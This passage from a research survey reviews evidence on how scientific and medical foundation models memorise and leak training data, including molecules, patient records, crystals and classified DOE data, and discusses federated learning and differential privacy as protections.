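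### Extraction from pretrained molecular models

An attacker can run a membership attack on a molecule only if they already know its structure. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Molecular Pre-Trained Models*, tried to recover unknown structures from pretrained graph networks, which firms may share as a starting point for their own predictors. Because these models do not generate molecules, the team proposed candidate structures and used the model's responses to choose the most promising, with a second network to narrow the search. They reported a considerable risk of extraction even when the attacker could only query the model.

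Huang and colleagues describe this as the first study of its kind. By December 2026 nobody appears to have published a similar test on a larger molecular foundation model such as MIST, so the result is an early warning that other teams have yet to confirm. An attacker who proposes enough plausible molecules will match some training molecules by luck, so a follow-up would need to measure how much the model's responses raise the match rate above chance.

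Developers pretrain many molecular models on public structures, and recovering those structures would do little harm. Companies are more likely to add their own test results during fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues' attack did not target.

### Language models adapted to medicine

Developers often adapt a general language model to medicine by training it further on medical text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured how much of that text these models can repeat. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and counted how often its continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. For comparison, they gave the same openings to general models without the extra medical training.

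| Medical model | Text tested | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron, 7 billion weights | Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% |
| Med-LLaMA3, 8 billion | Clinical guidelines | 5.77% | 11.33% |
| Meditron, 7 billion | Full research articles | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| Meditron, 7 billion | Research abstracts | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Me-LLaMA, 13 billion | Hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | 0.10% | 15.32% |

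The hospital notes are the most worrying case. The general model almost never completed them, so the medical model must have learned the wording during its further training. But much of that wording may be standard phrases that appear in thousands of notes, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much of it is about a particular patient.

Li and colleagues conclude that medical models memorise much more than general ones. Their figures support this for guidelines and hospital notes but not for research papers, where the extra training made little difference. As with general models, memorisation increased with model size and longer openings. The 70-billion-weight version of Meditron repeated guidelines about twice as often as the 7-billion-weight version.

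The team then fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The fine-tuned models became more accurate, but they also repeated 30 consecutive tokens in 2% to 30% of cases. The researchers used software to detect personal identifiers in the outputs for all 10,000 training records, then checked the results against the originals. They confirmed 3,192 identifiers, about one for every three records.

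Not all of these would expose a patient, because the team's definition of an identifier includes the names of hospitals and clinicians and a patient's profession, as well as names and dates. But a search for identifiers misses much of what patients want to keep private. When the researchers read 200 outputs themselves, they found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information, including stigmatised diagnoses and family relationships.

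### Harmless and sensitive recall

Li and colleagues call memorisation beneficial when a model accurately recalls a guideline or a drug's side effects, uninformative when it repeats boilerplate, and harmful when it reproduces patient information. They also count memorised exam answers as harmful because these make a model look more capable than it is, but this is a problem for testing rather than privacy.

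The researchers sorted 800 passages that the smaller Meditron model had copied by content. The largest group, 335 passages, described research methods and findings. Another 244 were disclaimers, permissions and editorial notes, and 118 gave information about drugs. This suggests that most copying by such a model is harmless, but all the passages came from guidelines and published research, and a model trained on hospital notes has far more private text to repeat.

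Later training did not reliably remove what a model had memorised. Medical models fine-tuned on new tasks retained up to 87% of the content they had memorised earlier. A hospital therefore cannot assume that training a model to answer exam questions has erased the patient notes it had memorised.

### Models of coded health records

Other medical models learn from coded events, such as diagnoses and laboratory results, rather than written notes. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained one of these, EHRMamba2, on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. To test it, they removed any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis from a patient's history and checked whether the model still generated that diagnosis.

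Given only a patient's age, the model did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. When the researchers supplied the first 50 codes, the AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. With those codes, the model predicted a mental health diagnosis in more than 30% of its simulated futures for 202 patients. About 72% of those patients had one, but the model missed almost nine in ten of all patients with such a diagnosis.

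These predictions may be ordinary medical inference, because 50 codes give a good model a lot of information. It is harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulations for a 48-year-old when it was given little more than a history of falls. To investigate such cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction disappeared, which might mean that the model had memorised a particular person's record. In the two examples they describe in detail, the predictions stayed much the same for people of similar age, which suggests a general pattern.

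The other tests found little leakage. A membership attack on 10,000 patient records showed no significant difference between training patients and others. A second model could not recover sensitive diagnoses from EHRMamba2's embeddings. The team also gave EHRMamba2 codes that appeared only once in the training data, and two of them led it to predict a sensitive condition. But those two codes were for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, so they already revealed the condition.

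*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) separated memory from medical inference more directly by comparing training patients with patients left out of training. The researchers trained a model with 49.5 million weights on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. When the model reconstructed 100 tokens from the middle of a patient's history, it did at most 0.7 percentage points better on training patients than on the others.

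The team also chose 300 training patients and 300 others, all diagnosed with depression. It gave the model just enough of each patient's history to distinguish them from every other patient in the training data. The best version of the model generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others. This result is reassuring for short prompts, but the diagnosis sometimes came so late in a patient's history that the model may have stopped generating before reaching it.

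For a more sensitive test, the researchers trained a second model with a canary at the end of every patient's record. Each canary was a label, A or B, assigned at random so that nothing in the patient's history could predict it. The model recovered the labels slightly better than chance for training patients, with an AUC of 0.549, and at chance for other patients. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model to only 1,000 patients, the AUC for training patients rose to 1.000. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, and the second model showed very little. But because each canary was a single random letter, the result does not show how much real medical information the original model had retained.

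### Medical image generators

Hospitals can use image generators to produce synthetic scans, which they hope to share in place of real ones. Most recent generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. If such a model has memorised a scan, it may produce a near-copy of a real patient's anatomy.

Two papers cite earlier studies that found high rates of memorisation in models of medical images. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes a study by Dar and colleagues that detected memorisation of about 37% of patients' scans across CT, MRI and X-ray models. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a test in which a model of a small set of blood vessel images leaked 59% of its training data and a model of a larger set of knee scans leaked 33%. These rates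 are far higher than those for models of coded records, but they are not directly comparable because a near-copy of a scan and an exact sequence of codes are different kinds of match.

Deciding what counts as a copy is hard because most chest X-rays look alike. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) argues that tests should focus on the anatomical details that distinguish one patient from another, and proposes an automated measure that does this. With a looser measure, X-rays of two different healthy patients could be counted as copies.

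Memorisation also depends on the type of generator and the captions. Akbar and colleagues found that diffusion models memorised brain scans and chest X-rays more readily than an older kind of generator did, especially when the dataset was small. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that traces of de-identification in the captions of chest X-rays increased memorisation. De-identification, which hospitals use to protect patients, may therefore make their images easier to recover.

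### Patients at high risk behind a low average

Most of these studies report averages across many patients. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk to each patient separately and found that a few were almost fully exposed to membership inference, even when attacks did little better than guessing on average.

They tested diagnostic classifiers, most of them small, on seven datasets that included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100. If the models that had seen a record were consistently more confident about it, an attacker could tell whether a new model had seen it too. The team calculated each record's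 AUC as:

AUC = Φ((mean confidence with the record − mean confidence without it) ÷ √(variance with it + variance without it))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the gap between the two means equals the combined spread in the denominator, the AUC is 0.84. A gap 1.64 times as large gives 0.95, which the researchers call near-perfect.

Such people can have almost no effect on an average. If one patient in 1,000 had an AUC of 0.99 and everyone else had 0.51, the average would still be about 0.51. Knolle and colleagues found that measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate can miss them too. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, guessing finds 0.01% of members. If an attack identified one patient in 10,000 with certainty and guessed for the rest, the true-positive rate would rise only to about 0.02%.

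Each patient's score was the highest among their records, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient. People with many records therefore tend to get higher scores. The mammogram dataset contained about 19 images per woman, and if the images' scores varied independently, chance alone would raise the highest from 0.50 to roughly 0.58. Chance could not plausibly produce a score of 0.95.

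Larger models exposed many more people. On the skin photographs, no patient had a near-perfect score with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a large model pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary images. The large model was also much better at diagnosis. The models differed in design, pretraining and image size as well as number of weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of these raised the risk.

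The most exposed 1% of records came disproportionately from small groups. In the emergency department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared in this 1% more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density and were given no cancer diagnoses.

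A real attacker could not train 200 models on random halves of a hospital's patients. To show that attacks with fewer resources are possible, Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single existing model for comparison, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an image came from, much as some attacks on language models detected an article's date.

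The harm also depends on what membership reveals. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that these attacks are a real threat only under strict and often improbable conditions. The attack must almost always be right. If the dataset covers only a sample of the population, or several people fit the same record, a person can plausibly deny that the record is theirs. Learning that someone once visited a large general hospital may do them little harm. Knolle and colleagues agree that context matters, but give the example of a model that predicts response to cancer immunotherapy, where membership in the training data reveals that a person has cancer.

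Their results also make the tests on coded records less reassuring. Tonekaboni and colleagues' membership test compared two groups of patients, and most of Stibbe and colleagues' results are averages, so either model could still have exposed a few individuals. Nobody has yet applied the patient-by-patient method to a generative health-record model, which would take a lot of computing because it requires training so many copies of the model.

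### What raises the risk in both fields

Small datasets leaked most in both fields, and pretraining does not remove this problem. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that labelled molecular datasets often contain only hundreds or thousands of examples, too few to train a large model well on their own. Pretraining on unlabelled molecules makes such datasets useful, so laboratories have more reason to fine-tune large models on the kind of dataset that leaked most in Krüger and colleagues' tests.

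Unusual records were also more exposed in both fields. Knolle and colleagues think their results support the theory that an accurate model must memorise some rare cases, and they expect some conflict between privacy and accuracy to be unavoidable for rare diseases. Removing the most exposed records before training might protect those patients, but it would make the model worse for others like them.

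Li and colleagues showed that language models can memorise patient records during fine-tuning, but there is no comparable test of a molecular foundation model. The closest is Krüger and colleagues' test of a network that took SMILES strings as input and used a component pretrained on public molecules. This network leaked more than their graph networks did, but it also differed from them in design, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

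An attacker can find candidates to test more easily for molecules than for medical records. A chemist can write down millions of plausible structures and check each one against a model, while an attacker who wants to test for a patient's scan must first obtain it. However, Knolle and colleagues could identify some patients in the emergency department data from only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

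Eli Lilly uses federated learning for TuneLab, but Knolle and colleagues point out that this method does not protect against membership attacks, because the attacks target the finished model.

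## Physics, engineering and classified data: what can be inferred without public tests

Researchers can test whether a medical model leaks training data by training their own copy on a database of hospital records. They can't do this with a model trained on classified weapons data, and if cleared staff ran such a test, the result would probably be classified too. People without clearance have to infer the risk by studying models trained on public data.

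The US Department of Energy (DOE) is the leading case because it holds so much open and classified data. It runs 17 national laboratories, supports about 40% of federal basic research in the physical sciences and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The National Academies list its main sources of data as large experimental facilities, supercomputer simulations and archives of nuclear weapons tests. Scientists who maintain the weapons often have to combine open and classified data, for example by comparing X-ray measurements of a material with simulations and classified records.

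The National Academies' committee asks whether training methods can "mathematically preclude" the leakage of controlled information. If they can, DOE could train one model on data it now keeps in separate compartments. Otherwise, the committee warns, some kinds of model "may prove fundamentally incompatible with DOE's mission constraints".

No useful model could meet this standard if it is taken literally. If controlled data improves a model's answers, the answers depend on the data, and a user can learn something about the data from them. The practical question is whether training can limit what users learn to what the data's owner is willing to reveal. The National Academies committee makes this harder by also recommending that large models have easy access to data across all of DOE's laboratories, to stop each laboratory from keeping its data to itself.

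### What the Genesis Mission has said

The Genesis Mission is DOE's programme to train scientific foundation models on federal datasets. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). The order requires DOE to build a computing platform with models for many scientific fields and secure access to open, proprietary and government data. The platform must follow classification, privacy and intellectual property rules.

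For users outside the government, the order requires careful vetting, model-sharing agreements, and "uniform and stringent" rules that include compliance with export controls. These rules must cover access to models as well as datasets, so DOE could restrict a model as tightly as the data behind it. But the order doesn't say whether a model trained on restricted data must carry the same restrictions, as NIH decided for models trained on genomic data. It also doesn't mention that a model can reveal its training data. By early December 2026, DOE did not appear to have published detailed rules that settle this.

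Meanwhile, in August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of models with downloadable weights for researchers, companies and the wider scientific community. The company Arcee AI is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, to help scientists with tasks such as updating old code and running simulations. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the model will train on reconstructions of real research projects, including code, data, logs, partial results and failed attempts. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, called it "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories".

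The main protection against leakage is to screen the material before training. Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* that the laboratories will supply "reviewed scientific materials". Other organisations can also offer data. According to the Department of Energy, they state how it may be handled, and each application then goes through five stages of review, including one on "rights and handling". In the first round, applications for pretraining data closed on 14 August, and selected contributors had to deliver the data by 28 August. Two weeks is a short time to check a large technical archive, although contributors may have reviewed theirs beforehand.

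If the screening works, the weights will contain no controlled data and leakage will do little harm, but if it fails, DOE can't recall the weights. DOE's announcements describe the review of contributions but not a leakage test of the finished model. DOE also says Genesis-Science-1 won't have blanket access to the department's computer systems, which limits the files the model can retrieve but not what it may have memorised in training.

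Classified work takes place on separate systems. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). "Restricted Data" is a legal term that covers information about nuclear weapons. A separate cloud keeps outsiders away from any models trained there, but it doesn't by itself limit a model's answers to what each user has a need to know.

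There is still time to set rules before most of the data enters a model. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that about 15 agencies and 70 other organisations had joined the mission by late November. But Gil said that preparing existing datasets for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

### Crystal generators

The most relevant public evidence comes from models that propose new crystals, which engineers might use in batteries or semiconductors. In *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, Negishi and Walsh (2026) checked the output of five such models, all trained on MP20, a public dataset of crystals with up to 20 atoms in their smallest repeating unit. They generated 10,000 crystals with each model, discarded those that were chemically implausible or unstable, and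 checked whether each remaining crystal duplicated one in the training data. If it didn't, they tried to reproduce it by taking a training crystal, swapping some elements for similar ones, such as platinum for palladium, and letting the atoms settle.

| Source of crystals | Reachable by swapping elements | Duplicates of training crystals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalite | 60.5% | 29.6% | 9.9% |
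| DiffCSP++ | 63.0% | 28.7% | 8.3% |
| WyckoffTransformer | 59.7% | 26.6% | 13.7% |
| MatterGen | 60.6% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| Chemeleon2 | 80.3% | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| Real crystals held out of training | 88.4% | 5.4% | 6.2% |

The last row is a baseline. The dataset contains near-identical entries, so some held-out crystals count as duplicates, and a model that had learned only general patterns might produce duplicates about 5% of the time. Four of the five models produced them at least 20% of the time. The exception, Chemeleon2, had received extra training to steer it away from known structures.

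The share of crystals reachable through element swaps was high among the generated crystals but even higher among real ones, so it isn't evidence of memorisation. Chemists have often discovered compounds by swapping elements.

MatterGen's duplicates were mostly highly symmetric crystals, which had few close neighbours in the training data. Negishi and Walsh interpret this as memorisation where examples are sparse. Many other structures were possible, since MP20 covers less than 5% of the possible arrangements for cubic crystals. Similarly, other studies found that unusual molecules and patients were more exposed.

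Still, a model might reproduce a simple crystal without having memorised it, if chemistry allows only a few stable ways to arrange the same elements. Retraining the generators without certain crystals would show how often this happens, but the study was about novelty and did not test this. It also wasn't an attack, since the researchers needed the training data to identify the duplicates. A competitor without that data would see only a list of plausible crystals. But if one in five came from a company's unpublished research, the list could be worth testing in a laboratory.

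A copy can also be hard to recognise. Microsoft's MatterGen team made one of the model's proposed compounds, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, to show that the model could find new materials. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this compound was essentially one first reported in 1971. The known compound was in the collection that the team used to check for novelty, and the training data contained several related versions. The check missed the match partly because tantalum and chromium atoms occupy the same sites at random in the known compound, while the model had proposed a regular arrangement. The published structures also looked different until Juelsholt rotated one by 90 degrees.

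This case shows that a leakage test which looks for exact matches could miss a crystal described differently. It doesn't prove memorisation, since the proposed proportions of tantalum and chromium differed from those of the known compound. The 20.5% duplicate rate may not apply to the version of MatterGen in this dispute, because it trained on far more data than the version in the table (608,000 materials, according to Microsoft's *MatterGen*).

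Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, propose a measure that handles differences in description better. They trained a neural network to give a crystal nearly the same numerical summary however it is rotated, shifted or divided into repeating units. Their method then pairs generated crystals with training crystals so that the total distance between the summaries is as small as possible. Each pair at distance x receives a penalty:

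penalty = M × (τ − x) if x is less than τ, and x − τ otherwise

A generated crystal is suspiciously close to a training crystal if the distance between them is below the threshold τ, and M sets how heavily to penalise such copies. The final score is the average penalty. In tests the score rose, as intended, when the researchers added copies of training crystals. But it also rises when a model produces unrealistic crystals, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate leakage. And because the score is an average, a few exact copies of valuable crystals would barely change it.

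### Atomic forces, weather and simulations

Chemists also train models to predict the forces between atoms, which lets them simulate materials much faster than they could by solving the equations of quantum mechanics. No membership inference test of such a model appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is Krüger and colleagues' study of drug molecules, but the networks it tested gave one yes-or-no prediction per molecule. A force model gives three numbers for every atom, and it's unclear whether this would make membership easier or harder to infer. The calculated forces are rarely secret, because anyone who knows the structure and has the right software can compute them. A company would worry more about revealing which structures it had studied.

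Weather models are a poor guide to the harm leakage could do, because they train mostly on public records of the atmosphere. Prithvi WxC, for example, has 2.3 billion weights and trained on 160 variables from MERRA-2, a public reconstruction of past weather. Someone who extracted a day's weather from it could have downloaded the same data. This would change if a laboratory fine-tuned such a model on restricted observations. The National Academies note that nuclear nonproliferation work often combines weather models with satellite images.

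Simulation surrogates are models that imitate a slower simulation, such as one of airflow through an engine. A match between a surrogate's output and its training data is especially weak evidence of memorisation, because a good surrogate should reproduce the simulation's results for any design, including those it trained on. To detect memorisation, a tester would have to check whether the surrogate is more accurate on training runs than on similar runs outside the training data.

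### Comparing the settings factor by factor

Tests on other models show what tends to raise or lower leakage, and some of those findings probably apply to physics and engineering. The table compares a large model pretrained on simulation or weather data with a model fine-tuned on a small restricted archive, such as records of a few hundred engine tests.

| Factor | Large pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on a small archive |
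|---|---|---|
| Corpus size | Less leakage, if it contains many separate runs | More |
| Repetition | More | More |
| Passes over the data | Less with a supply of new simulations, more with a fixed record | More |
| Uniqueness of records | Neither | More |
| Kind of output | Neither | More for text, neither for physical measurements |

In most tests, each record leaked less when it made up a smaller share of the training data. But corpus size is easy to misjudge in physics because a single record can be enormous. The National Academies describe reactor and fusion simulations with millions to trillions of values each. Two hundred simulations of 10 billion values each would contain 2 trillion values, four times the number of tokens in Hubble's larger corpus. But if the owner wants to protect the design behind each simulation, the dataset contains only 200 records.

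Simulation data is often repetitive even without exact copies. Engineers run the same design many times with small changes, and each run saves a long series of similar snapshots. As with Hubble's reworded biographies, a model might retain a design that appears in hundreds of slightly different runs. The particular settings of one run may be less likely to leak. Project files can also be repetitive, because code, logs and reports can all describe the same experiment.

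The number of **passes over the data** depends on whether the owner can make more of it. A laboratory with a supercomputer can keep generating simulations, so it may train its model on each one only once. Nobody can collect more observations of the past atmosphere or rerun an experiment at a facility that has closed, so developers have a reason to train on those records repeatedly. In tests on language models, extra passes made membership inference and extraction easier.

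Unique records were often the most exposed in leakage tests on molecular and patient data. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992, so its test archive is small and can't grow, and an unexpected result in it may have no close parallel. Many simulated outcomes, however, follow from well-known equations, so a model can learn to predict them without memorising the runs, even if no two runs are quite the same. The molecular and patient findings therefore don't show whether simulations as a whole are more or less likely to leak.

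Most extraction tests look for copied text or sequences. Their findings apply directly to a language model fine-tuned on technical reports, but provide little evidence about a model that produces a map of temperatures, in which every value might differ slightly from the original. An approximate map could still reveal a secret design, so the lack of exact copies does not show that the model is safe.

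These factors don't combine into a single score, because the tests behind them used different models and measured different things. But they suggest that the risk of memorisation is greatest when a language model is fine-tuned repeatedly on a small set of restricted reports. Li and colleagues did something close to this with hospital records and recovered thousands of identifiers. The risk is probably much lower for a surrogate trained once on a huge number of varied simulations.

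### When the secret is a number or a relationship

Tests for memorisation look for particular records, but the most valuable secret in an engineering archive may be something no single record contains, such as the temperature at which an alloy becomes brittle or how a part's lifetime depends on its thickness.

Suppose 400 tests each measure the same secret constant with a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, the typical error of their average is:

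10% ÷ √400 = 0.5%

Removing one test would usually change that average by only about 10% ÷ 400, or 0.025%. A model that had learned the average would behave almost identically with or without any given test, so membership inference would find almost nothing, even though the model would reveal the constant quite precisely.

A larger corpus makes this problem worse. With 40,000 tests, the error of the average would fall to 0.05%, and each test would affect the average even less. Adding data can therefore protect individual records while exposing the relationship between them.

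The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes property inference, in which an attacker learns something about a training dataset as a whole. In its example, an attacker might use a classifier trained on the recorded behaviour of malicious and harmless software to infer the environment where the software was tested. In engineering, an attacker might similarly learn that a company had tested a material only at very high pressures, which would hint at its intended use.

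To trace a sensitive prediction to a restricted archive, a laboratory would have to retrain the model without the whole archive, not just one record. If the prediction turned out to come from public data, the laboratory might still want to keep it secret, but restricting access to the archive would not help.

### When harmless items become sensitive together

Pieces of information can also become sensitive when combined. One document might give the size of a component, another the name of its supplier and a third the date of a test. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could reveal what a weapon programme is building and how far it has progressed. US classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items don't.

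Screening documents one at a time cannot easily prevent a model from combining facts from several of them into something sensitive. A set of 10,000 documents contains almost 50 million pairs and far more groups of three, which is too many for any team of reviewers to check. Reviewers could look for combinations they already know to be sensitive, but a model might connect facts that nobody had thought to compare.

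The problem applies to Genesis-Science-1 even if every contribution is unclassified. DOE's published review stages apply to each application, and DOE has not explained in its announcements whether anyone assesses the selected material as a whole. A determined analyst could already combine facts from public documents without a model, so the model adds the least risk where the sources are public and easy to find. It adds more risk with unpublished project files from several laboratories, which no outsider could have read together.

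In a secure laboratory, the safest response is to train a separate model for each compartment. But this gives up much of the benefit of a foundation model, which comes from learning across many sources. A compromise is to train a shared model only on material that all its users may see, and let it retrieve restricted files according to each user's permissions. The model would then learn nothing from the restricted files.

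### Why federated learning is not enough

Federated learning, the method behind Eli Lilly's TuneLab, appeals to organisations that can't pool their data. Each site uses its own records to calculate changes to the model's weights. A central computer averages these changes and returns the updated model for another round. The National Academies suggest analysing data this way at DOE's manufacturing plants, including the Kansas City Plant and the Y-12 National Security Complex, which make parts for nuclear weapons.

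This leaves no central database for a hacker to steal, but the finished model has still learned from all the records.

In the simplest version, each site calculates one change from all its records before sharing it. If site k has nₖ of the N records and calculates the change gₖ, the central computer applies:

combined change = (n₁ ÷ N) × g₁ + (n₂ ÷ N) × g₂ + … 

When each gₖ is the average of the changes suggested by the site's records, this is the same change that a single computer would calculate from the pooled data. Starting from the same weights, both methods would produce the same model, with the same memorised records. In practice, sites usually make many changes before sharing them, so the two models would differ. But the federated model would still have trained on every site's records, and storing them separately is no reason to expect it to forget them.

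Sites can encrypt their changes to the model so that the central computer sees only the total. This protects the exchange, because the changes can reveal training data, but it doesn't alter the finished model. DOE has also funded federated learning with differential privacy. Differential privacy does protect the finished model, but it would also do so if the sites pooled their data.

The Department of Energy's description of its American Science Cloud as "secure, federated" can also cause confusion. "Federated" here means that the cloud links computers, experiments and data at different facilities. It doesn't describe how much a model trained there would leak.

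Federated learning may even create a new route for classified information to pass between compartments. If several sites train a model together and each receives a copy, staff at one site can query it about work at the others without opening a restricted file.

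## Differential privacy and its cost in scientific accuracy

A leakage test covers only the attacks that testers know. Brown, Lee and colleagues point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that attacks improve over time, so a failed attack can't show that a model fully preserves privacy. Some people would therefore share only models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the trained model.

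The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever method an attacker uses, however much computing power they have and whatever they know about the other people in the data. It still applies if outside users fine-tune the finished model, compress it or study its internal activity, and it works the same way for text, DNA and crystals. Encryption does not provide this protection; *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* explains that a model trained on encrypted data still reveals what it has learned through its predictions.

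### The definition

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on a dataset D, then trains it again on D′, which is the same dataset without one person's record. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires that the record make little difference to how likely any of them is. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. For every set O of possible results:

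Pr[training on D gives a result in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a result in O] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε and δ were both zero, every result would be equally likely with or without the record, so the model could learn nothing from it. A larger ε lets the record affect the result more. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and developers often set it to about one divided by the number of records. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

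### How private training works

Ordinary training calculates how each record in a batch would change the model's weights, then applies the average of those changes. DP-SGD, the usual private method, limits each record's influence by shrinking any change larger than a fixed size down to that size. It then adds random noise to the average before updating the weights.

Suppose the size limit is 1 and each batch contains 1,000 records. Even an unusual record can move the average by at most 0.001. If the noise in each weight is also typically about 0.001, an observer will struggle to tell whether the record was in the batch. With a batch of 100,000, the record's largest effect and the noise both shrink to 0.00001, while patterns that most records share stay the same size. The model can therefore learn common patterns more clearly from large batches. But large batches also use each record more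 often, which weakens its protection unless the dataset grows too.

Each update reveals a little more about the records, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε for all of training. A laboratory must also add up the privacy loss from releasing several models. If it trains three models on the same patients at ε = 1 and publishes all three, the combined guarantee under the standard rule is only ε = 3.

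### What epsilon means for an attacker

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let O be all the models that would make an attacker conclude that a particular record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of such a model is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. This gives:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

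At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. At ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit of 99.97%, barely below 100%.

The same reasoning limits how confident an attacker can become. A positive result can multiply the attacker's starting odds by at most e^ε, whatever those odds are. The table applies this limit to an insurer who starts with a 50% belief that a customer took part in a study.

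| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Insurer's highest confidence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An attack that flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, like the one in the earlier example of a million candidates, is impossible at ε = 1 and would need an ε of at least 2.3. Since ε is an exponent, raising it from 1 to 8 makes the main limit about 1,100 times looser.

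### What counts as one record

A guarantee for "one record" may cover a person, a scan or a page of text, and McKenna and colleagues warn developers to choose this unit carefully. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document could span several units. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

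The standard way to calculate the guarantee for a group of linked records is to multiply ε by the number of records. Five linked records at ε = 1 have a group guarantee of only ε = 5, which raises the limit in the example from 0.27% to about 15%. A short document that appears seven times in VaultGemma's training data has a group guarantee of ε = 14, which offers no useful protection against membership inference.

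Genomes weaken the guarantees of differential privacy in two ways. First, DNA models train on sequences much shorter than a genome. If each sequence were 10,000 bases long, one person's 3 billion bases would fill 300,000 of them, and a guarantee for each sequence would give that person almost no protection. Second, relatives share DNA, which weakens even a guarantee for each person, though that would still be much better than one for each sequence. If five relatives took part in a study at ε = 1, the guarantee for a variant they all carry would weaken to ε = 5. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that family ties and the tendency to inherit neighbouring variants together weaken guarantees designed for independent records.

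A laboratory could treat each family as one record, but it would have to know who was related and decide how distant a relative to include. This still would not protect relatives who never joined the study, because a model could learn about their DNA from family members who did.

If a laboratory knows which repeated measurements belong together, it can limit the combined influence of all one patient's scans, or of every snapshot from one engine test, but sometimes it doesn't know. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, calculated ε for each image in a large collection of scans. Some patients had contributed several images, but the collection did not show which images came from the same patient, so the protection for those patients may have been much weaker than the published figure. At ε = 1 per image,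 the guarantee for a woman with 19 mammograms would weaken to ε = 19.

A secret that appears in many documents may have no natural unit for differential privacy to protect. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, which 300 reporters discussed for a year before publication. Deleting one reporter's messages would barely have reduced what a model could learn about the story. The same problem arises with a weapon design that engineers discuss in hundreds of reports, or a physical constant that a model can estimate by combining hundreds of tests.

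The owner could protect the secret by treating the whole archive as one record and choosing a small ε, but the model would then learn almost nothing from the archive. Drug companies that train a model together face a milder version of this tradeoff. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collaborative Drug Discovery* that hiding everything specific to one company takes more noise than hiding one molecule. Such projects usually have fewer than a dozen members, so enough noise to hide one company would probably also hide much of what the others contributed.

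### Accuracy of language models

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, drawing batches of about 518,000 sequences from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with the openings of about 1 million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

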